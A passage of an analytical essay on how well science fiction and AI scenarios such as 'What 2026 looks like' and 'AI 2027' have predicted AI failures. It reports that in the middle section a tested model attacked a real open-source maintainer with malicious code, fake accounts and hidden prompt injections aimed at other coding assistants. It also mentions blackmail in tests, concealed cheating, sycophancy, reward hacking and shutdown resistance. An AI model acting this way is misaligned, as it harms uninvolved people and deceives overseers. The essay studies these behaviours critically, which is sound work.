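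The 21.2 per cent for fictional machines comes from at most 51 decisions, one for each question. Two of the six works are *The Terminator* and *R.U.R.*, in which machines set out to exterminate humanity. The figure is therefore weak evidence about the other 818 works.

Sermanet and colleagues also had a language model label the reasons for bad decisions in a much larger set of 13,058 moments from 783 works. These were the ten most common labels.

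| Why the fictional machine chose badly | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Misinterpreted its directives | 14.8 |
| Utilitarian calculation | 14.6 |
| Conflicting goals | 11.9 |
| Questionable assessment of risk | 11.3 |
| Wrong conclusion | 5.9 |
| Self-preservation | 5.1 |
| Lack of common sense | 3.7 |
| Lack of empathy | 0.5 |
| Emergent behaviour | 0.4 |
| Strategic advantage | 0.3 |

Nearly all these machines go wrong while reasoning about what to do. Emergent behaviour is almost absent, and that category would presumably include faults that arise unexpectedly from training, such as the emergent misalignment that Betley and colleagues found. This fits the earlier difficulty in finding any story that anticipated such faults.

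The smaller differences in the table are less reliable because the model sometimes got plots wrong. In one of its questions, Skynet, the defence network in *The Terminator*, launches nuclear missiles to preserve life on the planet. In the film, Skynet sees people as a threat to itself. Sermanet and colleagues noticed the mistake and argued that a benchmark need not match the scripts. But if the model made the same mistake when labelling motives, it would have recorded a case of self-preservation as a utilitarian calculation. Self-preservation may therefore be more common in fiction than the recorded 5.1 per cent.

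Their boldest conclusion, about the top row, is that plots about misread orders don't fit modern AI, because Gemini usually recognised what people would want. They extend this to Bostrom's paperclip maximiser in what they call the "Paperclip Paradox", arguing that an AI that makes such trivial mistakes about its instructions may be powerful at some narrow task but is unlikely to be powerful in general. They also tried to prompt the model into a paperclip disaster with altered versions of the scenario, but failed.

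But Bostrom's machine could understand that its makers would be horrified and still want paperclips, because understanding what people value does not make a system share their values. The benchmark tests only this understanding. Gemini marked answers as acceptable or not, and never had a task of its own that it could finish sooner by doing something harmful.

### What a model says and what it does

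A security incident in July 2026 provides evidence about how AI models behave. On July 28 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine test of hacking skills. One of the models involved, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, was tasked with retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

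In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It then created several fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. The attack did no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute's researchers did not at first know when the model had understood that it was acting in the real world. To find out more, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the episode without internet access in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026). During long tasks, a model periodically summarises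 its work and continues from the summary. They took the summary from just before the malicious submission, added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the rules allowed one.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would do harm and was out of bounds. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section saying "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often continued in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

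Good answers are therefore poor evidence of good conduct, which undermines the main support for the Paperclip Paradox. But Sermanet and colleagues were partly right about the plots. Mythos 5 knew what it had to retrieve, so it did not misread its order as a genie in a folk tale might. Its mistakes were about whether the maintainer was real, and they all favoured carrying on. For example, it often treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as proof that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting the view that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured conclusions that let a model finish its task, though they had no access to the training details.

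Perhaps the nearest well-known plot is that of Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game* (1985), in which a boy wipes out an alien species in what he takes to be a training simulation. Adults have deceived him into believing this, whereas Mythos 5 came to its false belief largely on its own.

Some of this behaviour may be specific to the test. UK AISI told The Record that its design choices had "to some degree" enabled it, and the replays covered only hacking challenges. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, while two of the models never did. Newer Claude models did so rarely or never, but they also more often identified the scenarios as possible alignment tests, so the figures may overstate their improvement.

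### Thirty-five lessons from the screen

Chris Noessel, a designer who writes about the technology in films, collected films and television series from *Metropolis* (1927) to 2017 for Sci-fi Interfaces' *Untold AI*. He asked what each one implies people should do about AI now and sorted the answers into 35 lessons; a story could have more than one. He did the sorting and counting by hand. He calls the work more a craft than a science, and other people would no doubt have tagged some of the films differently.

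The most common lesson is that AI will be a useful servant, followed by the lesson that evil people will use it for evil. Machines that seek to subjugate humanity come third, and machines that deceive people come fourth. Film-makers have therefore paid more attention to misuse by people than the genre's reputation suggests. Deception has become more common in recent productions. Forecasters also take the danger of faked media seriously, though Daniel Kokotajlo overestimated AI propaganda in his scenario.

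Surprising interpretations of instructions rank only 26th in Noessel's count, although misread directives rank first in *SciFi-Benchmark*. The counts differ partly because Noessel tagged the message of a whole story, while *SciFi-Benchmark* used a language model to label single decisions in books as well as films. Noessel also had separate categories for machines that pursue a goal unreasonably far (23rd) and machines that resist changes to a harmful goal (25th). The two counts can therefore be used to support opposite claims about how much of science fiction is about misunderstood orders.

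Noessel then compared the films with manifestos from groups of AI researchers and other experts. He condensed the manifestos into a list of demands and looked for demands that no film covered and lessons that no manifesto mentioned. Several demands have no obvious counterpart among his 35 lessons, including those for AI systems that report how confident they are, for liability law, and for help with labour markets that AI disrupts. Noessel did not expect films to cover the demand for better design tools, because design and research are "just not cinegenic". Leaving out design and research is a serious gap for anyone looking for failure modes, since problems such as faulty reward signals and missing tests arise during development.

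He also compared the lessons with the productions' scores on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. Productions in which AI leaves its users weaker or less skilled averaged 95 per cent, while those in which a machine spontaneously becomes conscious averaged 42 per cent. The averages are rough, partly because he gave every episode of *Black Mirror* the same score. Still, they suggest that stories about people gradually losing strength or skills can make good drama.

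Noessel judged films against what experts were already saying in about 2018, so his method can show where writers lagged behind experts, but it can't identify a failure that experts had missed. Neither list mentions flattery, for example, though the manifestos' demand that AI should not do what people don't want is broad enough to cover flattery and almost any other fault.

### Machine learning goes missing

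Most current AI comes from machine learning, in which engineers repeatedly adjust a system's numerical settings until it performs well on a body of data, rather than writing its rules by hand. In the *SFRA Review* essay *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction*, Walton finds little sign of this in the fiction of the past decade or so, especially in short stories. Writers still mostly ask twentieth-century questions, such as whether machines can feel, whether people can love them and whether they will rebel. Hugh Howey's story "Machine Learning" (2018), about robots that build a space elevator and turn against their makers, has little to do with machine learning apart from one short passage.

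Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2021) comes closer. Engineers often can't say why a trained model gave a particular answer. Near the end of the book, a scientist wants to open up the robot Klara to see how she works. But Klara narrates the novel and frequently explains herself. Walton points out that she is hard to understand in the way a person is, which is quite unlike the difficulty of understanding a model made of several billion numbers.

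Walton thinks this habit of giving machines human minds does damage. Many harms from AI have no close human equivalent, such as unfair decisions by automated systems, pollution from computing, or a public sphere full of machine-made falsehoods. Framing them as a robot uprising hides how they work and who suffers most. On this view, science fiction may be an especially bad way to think about AI.

That goes too far, because a story can get a failure right without depicting the technology. Sheckley wrote *Watchbird* when machine learning barely existed, yet his birds extend a learned definition much as some later systems did. Fiction can also depict machine learning directly. In *AI 2041* (2021), Kai-Fu Lee, who ran Google's business in China, and the novelist Chen Qiufan pair stories with explanatory essays. In one story, an insurer's learning system raises a Mumbai family's premiums as the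 daughter grows close to a boy from a low caste. Nobody programmed the system to be prejudiced; it used a pattern in its data to reduce the insurer's risk. But researchers had documented this kind of discrimination years earlier, so the story explained a known failure mode.

### A drone that never killed anyone

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference at the Royal Aeronautical Society in London about a simulated drone. The drone, he said, earned points by destroying missile sites, but a human operator could forbid a strike. Each refusal kept it from earning points, so it killed the operator. When its trainers taught it that killing the operator was bad, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to control it.

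The society included this in an online summary of the conference, and within days news outlets around the world reported that an AI drone had killed its operator in a simulation. The Air Force denied running any such test. Hamilton then told the society that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military.

Hamilton said that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. He had a point, because systems that learn from rewards do exploit loopholes. In 2016 OpenAI described an agent that was supposed to win a boat race but instead drove in circles, repeatedly hitting targets that earned points. An invented case is a reasonable way to draw attention to that danger in a weapon.

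A real simulation would have forced its designers to settle questions that the story leaves open. They would have had to include an operator whom the drone could kill, let it fire on its own side, and let it attack missile sites when no operator was there to object. The last rule largely determines whether the failure appears, because a drone that needed permission for each strike would stop earning points once it killed the operator. Readers of a novel know that the author chose the ending, but people who thought they were reading a test result had no reason to ask about that rule.

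### Robots with red eyes

Pictures can mislead people even when the article beneath them is sound. The Future of Life Institute, Emilia Javorsky's organisation, notes on its page about common AI myths that articles on the dangers of AI often carry a picture of an evil-looking robot with a weapon. The institute says the main concern is a capable system with the wrong goals, which needs an internet connection but no body. Noessel used this page to decide which of the films' lessons were myths.

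Some evidence suggests that the public thinks of AI as robots. *"Scary Robots"* (2019), by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, reports a survey of 1,078 people in Britain, about a quarter of whom explained AI in terms of robots. A survey like this can't separate the influence of news pictures from that of films, toys or factory machinery.

The *Terminator* films are a better guide to AI failure than the metal skulls that editors use to illustrate articles, because the pictures leave out why Skynet attacked. In the 1991 sequel, a character explains that its operators had panicked and tried to switch it off. Omohundro later argued that a system with almost any goal would resist being shut down.

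### Reading Butler too literally

A more serious charge is that the people who build AI have mistaken fiction for science. Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, traces the fear of superintelligent machines to literal readings of novels. In a 1951 talk, Alan Turing cited Samuel Butler's satire *Erewhon* (1872), whose characters destroy all machinery less than 271 years old in case it evolves and takes over. Butler later called their reasoning a "specious misuse of analogy", but Turing took its conclusion seriously. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously, and Heffernan argues that later enthusiasts for human enhancement took it seriously with little evidence of their own. She believes that fear of rogue machines lets the AI industry avoid facing the environmental and social damage it causes.

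Heffernan is right that *Erewhon* is a joke and that a joke proves nothing, but Turing also gave reasons of his own. He thought that machines would improve by conversing with one another and would not die, and he cited Butler to illustrate where this might lead. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every such activity could design better machines still. Both arguments may be wrong, but neither depends on *Erewhon*, just as Bostrom's argument does not depend on his paperclip example.

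The evidence has also changed since 2023. Heffernan quotes a list of dangers from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which includes AI systems that pursue flawed objectives and use deception. Mythos 5 created fake accounts to deceive a real programmer, and people learned of it from security logs and transcripts. That is far from showing that AI will exterminate anyone, but pointing to the fear's literary origins no longer answers it. Her psychological explanation for the industry's fear would also be hard to test. An industry can both damage the climate and build machines that it fails to control.

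In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball argues that the AI industry imposed the extinction story, and could do so because there was a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines to draw on. He wrote this in October 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Ball also complains, fairly, about interviewers who assume that people who build a technology must know best about its future.

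But several of his own examples are evidence against the idea that the industry imposed the story. Bostrom was a philosopher at Oxford when he published *Superintelligence*, Stephen Hawking was a physicist, and Coxon was attacking the companies that had employed him. Companies may well benefit when people think their products are immensely powerful, but that does not explain why outsiders made the same argument decades before these companies existed.

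### Did extinction stories distort the law?

Such stories could do more harm than a false news report if they misled lawmakers. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. In some of the papers, loss of control depends on machines becoming conscious, and one suggests that an AI will develop motives once it becomes aware of its own mortality. A similar idea, that machines spontaneously acquire consciousness or emotions, came tenth on Noessel's list of film lessons. The review leaves out much of the debate, which Bareis and colleagues acknowledge takes place in blogs and books.

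Bareis and colleagues also argue that the narrative has influenced policy. In a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning about extinction. The Center also helped to draft SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for AI models and made companies liable for some harms. Critics whom Bareis and colleagues cite say that such proposals steered the American debate towards speculative threats and away from harms that people already suffer.

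These examples show that the warnings reached lawmakers, but not that lawmakers neglected other problems as a result. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because it singled out the largest models whether or not they were used in risky settings. His office noted that he had signed 17 other bills on generative AI in the previous 30 days, including several on faked images and video. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before the public warnings of 2023, and much of the final law deals with present uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants, scoring credit and helping the police.

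Another example from Bareis and colleagues is evidence against their claim. They write that ties between the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance helped to bring existential risk to the centre of American policy. But Andreessen treats talk of existential risk as an enemy of progress in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), and Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

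Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction charge in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, participants who read headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic threat became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation. Legislative time is more limited than people's capacity for worry, so a committee might still drop one bill to make room for another. To show that this happened, critics would need to identify a measure against present harms that lawmakers set aside because they were working on extinction risk.

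## Predictions by science fiction writers and scenario authors, scored

Stories are hard to score as predictions because they seldom give dates and an author can always deny having predicted anything. Asimov said he had no gift for prophecy. Big Issue recounts that his story "Everest", which predicted that no climber would reach the top of the mountain, came out seven months after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay had done so. But science fiction writers have also made explicit predictions in essays and interviews, and some people who worry about AI now write scenarios with dates and figures. These can be checked against what happened.

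### Marking one prediction

Arb, a research consultancy, gives each prediction two marks. Correctness is 0 for a clear miss, 1 for a near miss or an ambiguous case, and 2 for a clear hit. Difficulty runs from 1 to 5. A 1 means that people already generally knew the thing, a 2 that experts agreed on it, a 3 that it was speculative but followed a trend, a 4 that it ran ahead of the trend or was oddly detailed, and a 5 that there was no trend to follow. Arb's spreadsheet then combines these marks with a weight for the kind of prediction and the number of years ahead:

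score = (correctness × difficulty ÷ 10) × weight × log₁₀(years ahead)

The weight is 1 for predictions purely about technology, 0.66 for those that also involve the economy and 0.33 for those that involve culture.

In his 1986 book *July 20, 2019*, Clarke predicted that AI in 2019 would be "flirting with the beginnings of human-level abilities". Arb's marker judged this "not right but not totally wrong" and gave it 1 for correctness and 3 for difficulty. Its score is (1 × 3 ÷ 10) × 1 × 1.52, or about 0.46, with the factor of 1 because the prediction is purely about technology and 1.52 because it looks 33 years ahead.

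The same book said that engineers were working on "computers that program computers" and that thousands of programmers would have to retrain. This scored 0 because it had not happened by 2019, although programs that write programs were a large business six years later. The book also said that, with the military paying for robots, people should start worrying about "a higher level of values". Arb's marker called this "almost too vague to mean anything", but gave it full marks for correctness and a total of 0.91. For someone looking for failure modes, the prediction about programmers is more useful than the remark about values, because it names a specific change and the people it would hurt. The remark doesn't tell anyone what to look for, yet it scored twice as high as the prediction about human-level AI.

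### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Arb scored hundreds of predictions by three leading science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had asked for the study. He explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he wanted people who had thought about the future but were famous for something other than predicting it correctly. In about eight weeks, Arb collected 475 files, roughly a third of the three men's nonfiction, and pulled out every prediction related to technology that it could find.

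Arb took nothing from these writers' novels and stories, so the study shows how well they predicted when speaking for themselves, not whether Herbie or HAL was a good forecast. Most of the predictions had no date, and Arb generally assumed that their time horizon matched the average for the same author's dated predictions. The table covers predictions with time horizons of at least 30 years. "Hard" predictions have a difficulty of 4 or 5.

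| Author | Right | Ambiguous or near miss | Wrong | Right, ignoring ambiguous (%) | Right, out of all (%) | Hard ones right, ignoring ambiguous (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 14 | 29 | 44 | 35 | 48 |
| Clarke | 129 | 48 | 148 | 47 | 40 | 58 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 7 | 41 | 32 | 28 | 6 |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents and books on the screens of their phones. He also expected ground traffic to float a foot or two in the air. Heinlein wrote in one place, correctly, that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another, incorrectly, that medicine would have conquered it.

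Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein all predicted technology more accurately than its effects. Asimov got 73 per cent of his purely technological predictions right. Subtracting these from his total leaves 12 right and 25 wrong, or 32 per cent, for predictions about how technology would affect the economy or culture. The same calculation gives Clarke 51 per cent on technology and 40 per cent on its effects, and Heinlein 41 and 19 per cent. Scientific American's *Asimov's Predictions from 1964* also concludes that technology was relatively easy to foresee and human nature was not. This is discouraging for using fiction to find AI failures, because many of them depend on what users click, what managers tolerate and what companies neglect to test.

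### Two readings of the same marks

Karnofsky calls the combined record "mediocre" but far from hopeless. Asimov impresses him most because about half of his detailed predictions were right, which Karnofsky doubts anyone could achieve by guessing blindly. He argues that if novelists can do this well off the cuff, AI forecasts that took researchers thousands of hours deserve to be taken at least as seriously.

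The software engineer Dan Luu is much harsher. He marked the predictions of well-known futurists listed on Wikipedia and found that none of those he could score got more than 10 per cent right. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 7 per cent and the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent. Luu counts a near miss as a miss, and thinks that Karnofsky repeatedly rounds up. He would also throw out many of the predictions that Arb marked as right. One was only that people "may well" make full use of computers to foster creativity, which no outcome could prove false. Others were that some existing trend would become more important.

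Near misses explain little of the disagreement. Clarke's score falls only from 47 to 40 per cent if every prediction in the ambiguous column counts as wrong. Vague predictions probably matter more, and so does the choice of people, since Luu accepts that the three novelists would still score well above his futurists under stricter marking. The two also disagree because Karnofsky asks whether people can make surprising predictions that are reasonably likely to come true, while Luu asks whose methods are worth relying on. Being right 45 per cent of the time would meet Karnofsky's standard but not Luu's.

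Neither has a good baseline, because nobody knows how many such predictions would come true by chance. The difficulty ratings are meant to help, but the raters already knew what had happened, so hindsight may have made some predictions look easy. For example, Arb gave a difficulty of only 2 to Clarke's 1986 prediction that students would send term papers to professors by computer.

Professional scenario writers have scored about the same as the novelists. Herman Kahn, a former RAND strategist who did much to popularise scenarios, published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener in 1967. Karnofsky cites a 2002 assessment that judged about 45 per cent of the book's forecasts accurate. The researcher Luke Muehlhauser interprets Kahn and Wiener as claiming 90 to 95 per cent confidence, which would make them badly overconfident.

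### A history of the future, written in 2021

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, which describes the next five years of AI. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and continued year by year. He chose this method because most authors start with an ending and arrange the story to reach it. Working forwards should reduce good-story bias, though a writer can still pick the more exciting of two possible next steps.

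Jonny Spicer scored the predictions for 2022 to 2024 in February 2025, using Arb's scale. His yearly figures add up to 19 predictions fully right, 9 ambiguous or partly right and 7 wrong, out of 35. (His own totals row gives 8 and 6 for the last two groups, which adds up to only 33.) The share fully right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. The average correctness was 1.34 out of 2, compared with 0.91 for Asimov's predictions in the table above, but Asimov was predicting at least ten times as far ahead. Spicer spent about an hour on the scoring and relied mostly on intuition. He thought technical claims seemed to have held up better than claims about society, which is also the pattern in Arb's figures for the novelists.

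Several of the technical predictions were specific and far from obvious. The scenario had models writing notes to themselves before answering, a technique researchers later called chain of thought. It had "bureaucracies" of AI components working together on a task, much as teams of AI agents do now. It also predicted that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger than about letting them run for longer. Other predictions had the wrong date. The scenario had the United States restricting chip exports to China in 2024 and AI matching people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but *Introducing AI 2027* points out that both happened in 2022.

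Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the scenario with Kokotajlo, who thought reality had followed it more closely than he had expected. Kokotajlo conceded that he had overestimated how quickly companies would build new chip factories and wrongly expected AI companions that play video games with their users. Processing the game images is expensive and would bring in little revenue, which he might have realized in 2021 by doing a rough calculation.

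His largest error was about propaganda. In the scenario, political campaigns and governments train models to change people's opinions, rewarding them for evidence that opinions have changed. By 2026 the internet has split into four territories, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin, and Mormons have built a "Christian Coalition" with its own email and social network. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had "basically missed this". He had assumed that American technology companies would keep moderating in favour of the left, but they largely stopped. It would also be hard for a company to train a chatbot to change people's minds, because it would struggle to measure whether the chatbot had succeeded.

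He remains unsure because the people who run covert campaigns don't publish their results. That is a fair point about hidden persuasion, but the prediction was still wrong. The scenario described rival internets that anyone could see, and they don't exist.

### A scenario marked by its own authors

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) used the same method on a larger scale, with about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Its story runs from clumsy AI agents in mid-2025 to the automation of AI research and then superintelligence in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

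In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that the quantities they had predicted were moving at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. The score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, was predicted to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of the year, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.

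The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Grouping them by category gives 58 to 66 per cent, while treating each one separately gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the lower figures, which are less favourable to them. By July 2026, with more data, they had raised their estimate to about 75 per cent.

In November they had a much bigger surprise. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, a level the scenario does not reach until five months later. In February,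 AI's contribution to AI research had been behind the scenario's schedule.

Their statistical model had done worse than their story on this item. Less than three months earlier, even the version with Kokotajlo's relatively bullish assumptions had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November. They now all think that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. The story and the model provide one of the few direct comparisons between an imaginative and an analytic method used by the same people. But it is a single comparison, and someone who had trusted the story over the data in February would have been wrong about most of the other quantities.

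### Forecasters without a story

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd puts the scenario *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70 to 90 per cent as fast as it predicted.

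A survey of 421 forecasters offers another comparison, because they gave numbers without any narrative. Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior, mostly with some experience in AI, and more worried than most people about what AI might do.

| Quantity | Who forecast it | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | *AI 2027* | 85% | 74.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | Survey median | 88% | 80.9% |
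| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, end of 2025 | Survey median | 40% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Survey median | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027* | $38bn | About $65bn |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90bn | $100bn by July |

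The scenario did well, but storytelling may not be the reason. When progress is faster than almost everyone expected, the people who predicted the most progress look best, whatever their method. Todd found that the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, and that adding up to a year to their predictions would have worked quite well. The survey's forecasters also expected unusually fast progress. Without writing a story, they were almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks and underestimated two others. They and *AI 2027* made the same mistake about SWE-bench Verified.

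### Predicting what goes wrong

Most of these scores concern capability, meaning what AI can do and how much people pay for it. A forecaster can get all of that right without knowing how the systems will fail. The two scenarios make far fewer predictions about failure, and nobody seems to have graded those separately. The following are rough scores for the main ones on Arb's scale, though another grader might well differ by a point on some.

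| Predicted failure | Written | Expected | What happened | Correctness | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot stalls because training rewards long conversations | 2021 | 2024 | GPT-4o flattered users after training partly on their clicks, 2025 | 1 | 3 |
| Propaganda and censorship by AI divide the internet | 2021 | 2024–26 | No such division | 0 | 3 |
| Models act treacherously in contrived tests, and few people are shocked | 2021 | 2025 | Models blackmailed people in Anthropic's tests, and commentators argued over what it meant | 2 | 4 |
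| A model tells researchers what they want to hear | 2025 | Late 2025 | GPT-4o's flattery, within weeks | 2 | 1 |
| A model hides evidence that it failed a task | 2025 | Late 2025 | Models concealed cheating in experiments | 2 | 1 |

The stalling chatbot in *What 2026 looks like* was nearly right as a prediction. In the scenario, developers reward a model for keeping people talking, notice that it is "blatantly stalling", and fix the reward. The actual symptom was different, but the cause was similar, since in both cases developers used a measure of users' immediate behaviour as a proxy for what was good for them. The scenario also correctly predicted that the developer would fix the fault quickly once people noticed. But the general idea was not new in 2021, as OpenAI's boat-racing agent had exploited a badly chosen reward five years earlier.

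The prediction about tests deserves the highest mark for its detail. In the scenario, researchers set up situations in which a model could apparently gain by treachery, and some models press buttons marked "kill all humans". The press covers this eagerly, but few people change their minds, because in other contrived situations the models refuse to press the button or write that Islam is true. Kokotajlo included the Islam example as a kind of control, since pressing a button may be weak evidence about a model that can be talked into any religion. He later tried the Islam example on ChatGPT and told Collier that he had mostly succeeded after a lot of coaxing.

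Even so, this prediction is mainly about researchers and their audience. The scenario's explanation, that AI behaviour is whimsical and anyone can find evidence for anything, fits the later evidence less well. Claude Mythos 5 kept up its attack on a software project even when Järviniemi and colleagues gave it ample evidence that its target was a real person. That behaviour was not whimsical, and the original attack took place outside any simulation.

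The newer scenario's two correct predictions were easy to make. Its fictional model of late 2025 flatters researchers and, in rigged demonstrations, hides that it has failed. Researchers had already found both sycophancy and deception in language models by the end of 2023, so the authors were predicting that known faults would persist. They also wrote that ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. Within a few months, families were describing relatives who had developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots.

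Neither scenario was therefore clearly the first to describe a failure, although the 2021 one comes close with its account of the tests. The failures that matter most to their authors are also the hardest to score. In a comment below *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo said that AI takes over in his unfinished draft for 2027. He had stopped at 2026 because he found writing about a takeover "difficult and confusing". The published story therefore ends just before its worst failure, and he thought many readers had found it plausible without realising where it was heading. *AI 2027* does include the takeover, but most of it is set in a year that has not yet begun.

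The survey's forecasters estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' risks during 2025. They gave a 60 per cent chance for cybersecurity and 65 per cent for models acting autonomously, and Epoch AI judged that both ratings had gone up. They gave only 30 per cent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, because many of them doubted that a model could give much help to someone without expertise, but that rating also went up. These estimates are useful, but a survey like this cannot identify risks that OpenAI has not already listed.

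### A question he had not thought to ask

The last part of Kokotajlo's scenario deals with chatbot "class consciousness", his term for the shared account that chatbots and their users develop of what chatbots are and what they want. He told Collier that he "only thought to ask the question" once he had reached that point in writing the story.

The method could have led him to this prediction step by step. By 2026 in the story, hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots, so someone describing an ordinary day has to decide what they talk about. Many users would ask the chatbot how it feels. Its first answers would be inconsistent and embarrassing, so its makers would train it to stick to one account. A flat denial of having feelings would bore users, so he expected competition to favour chatbots that spoke of pain, pleasure and injustice. Someone who started with a list of AI risks might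 never have reached this prediction.

Kokotajlo's answer was partly right. Companies did at first have chatbots say they were language models without feelings, and some later moved away from this. Anthropic, for instance, wrote a long "constitution" to shape Claude's character. Kokotajlo now thinks he gave market forces too much weight, since the companies seem to have acted more from conviction. In the summer of 2025, some users and chatbots developed a quasi-mystical way of talking about AI consciousness, called spiralism. Kokotajlo regards this as an example of what he described, but doesn't claim to have foreseen that such conversations would get into training data and reinforce themselves.

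Kokotajlo's account is the most direct testimony so far that imagination can lead to discoveries, but he was recalling his own thinking more than four years later. A dated record of the question exists, which helps, but it doesn't explain why he thought of it. Nobody knows what he would have asked if he had spent the same weeks on a conventional analysis. The same method also didn't lead him to ask what it would cost a chatbot to watch a video game.

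He claims less for scenarios in general than his admirers do, and recommends them as a complement to numerical forecasts. Writing out the steps may show that a possibility is more coherent than one had assumed, or that it has plot holes that nobody can fix. It also helps people who argue in abstractions such as "fast" and "slow" progress find out whether they disagree. In the 2021 post he admitted that the exercise had made it "painfully obvious how little I know about the future".

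Kokotajlo's knowledge probably explains much of what the scenario got right. He told Collier that he had extrapolated the growth of models from trends that Ajeya Cotra had studied, and then asked what people would obviously try next with the technology they had. In his comment on the scenario, he called those trends a skeleton and wrote that "the story was flesh on those bones". Luu's results fit this explanation. The good predictors he found, such as the engineer Steve Yegge and Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, knew their subject in detail and reviewed their mistakes, and they did not write future histories.

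The skeleton explains the correct predictions about model size and computing power better than those about treachery tests and chatbots' accounts of themselves. The narrative may have contributed to the latter, but it also produced the prediction of four rival internets. Kokotajlo wrote the scenario for a workshop where other people were writing their own, and he has challenged critics to find a story from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate. Grading the other participants' stories would show whether the format helped people who knew less, or whether his is just the one people remember.

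## Wargames and role-play about AI

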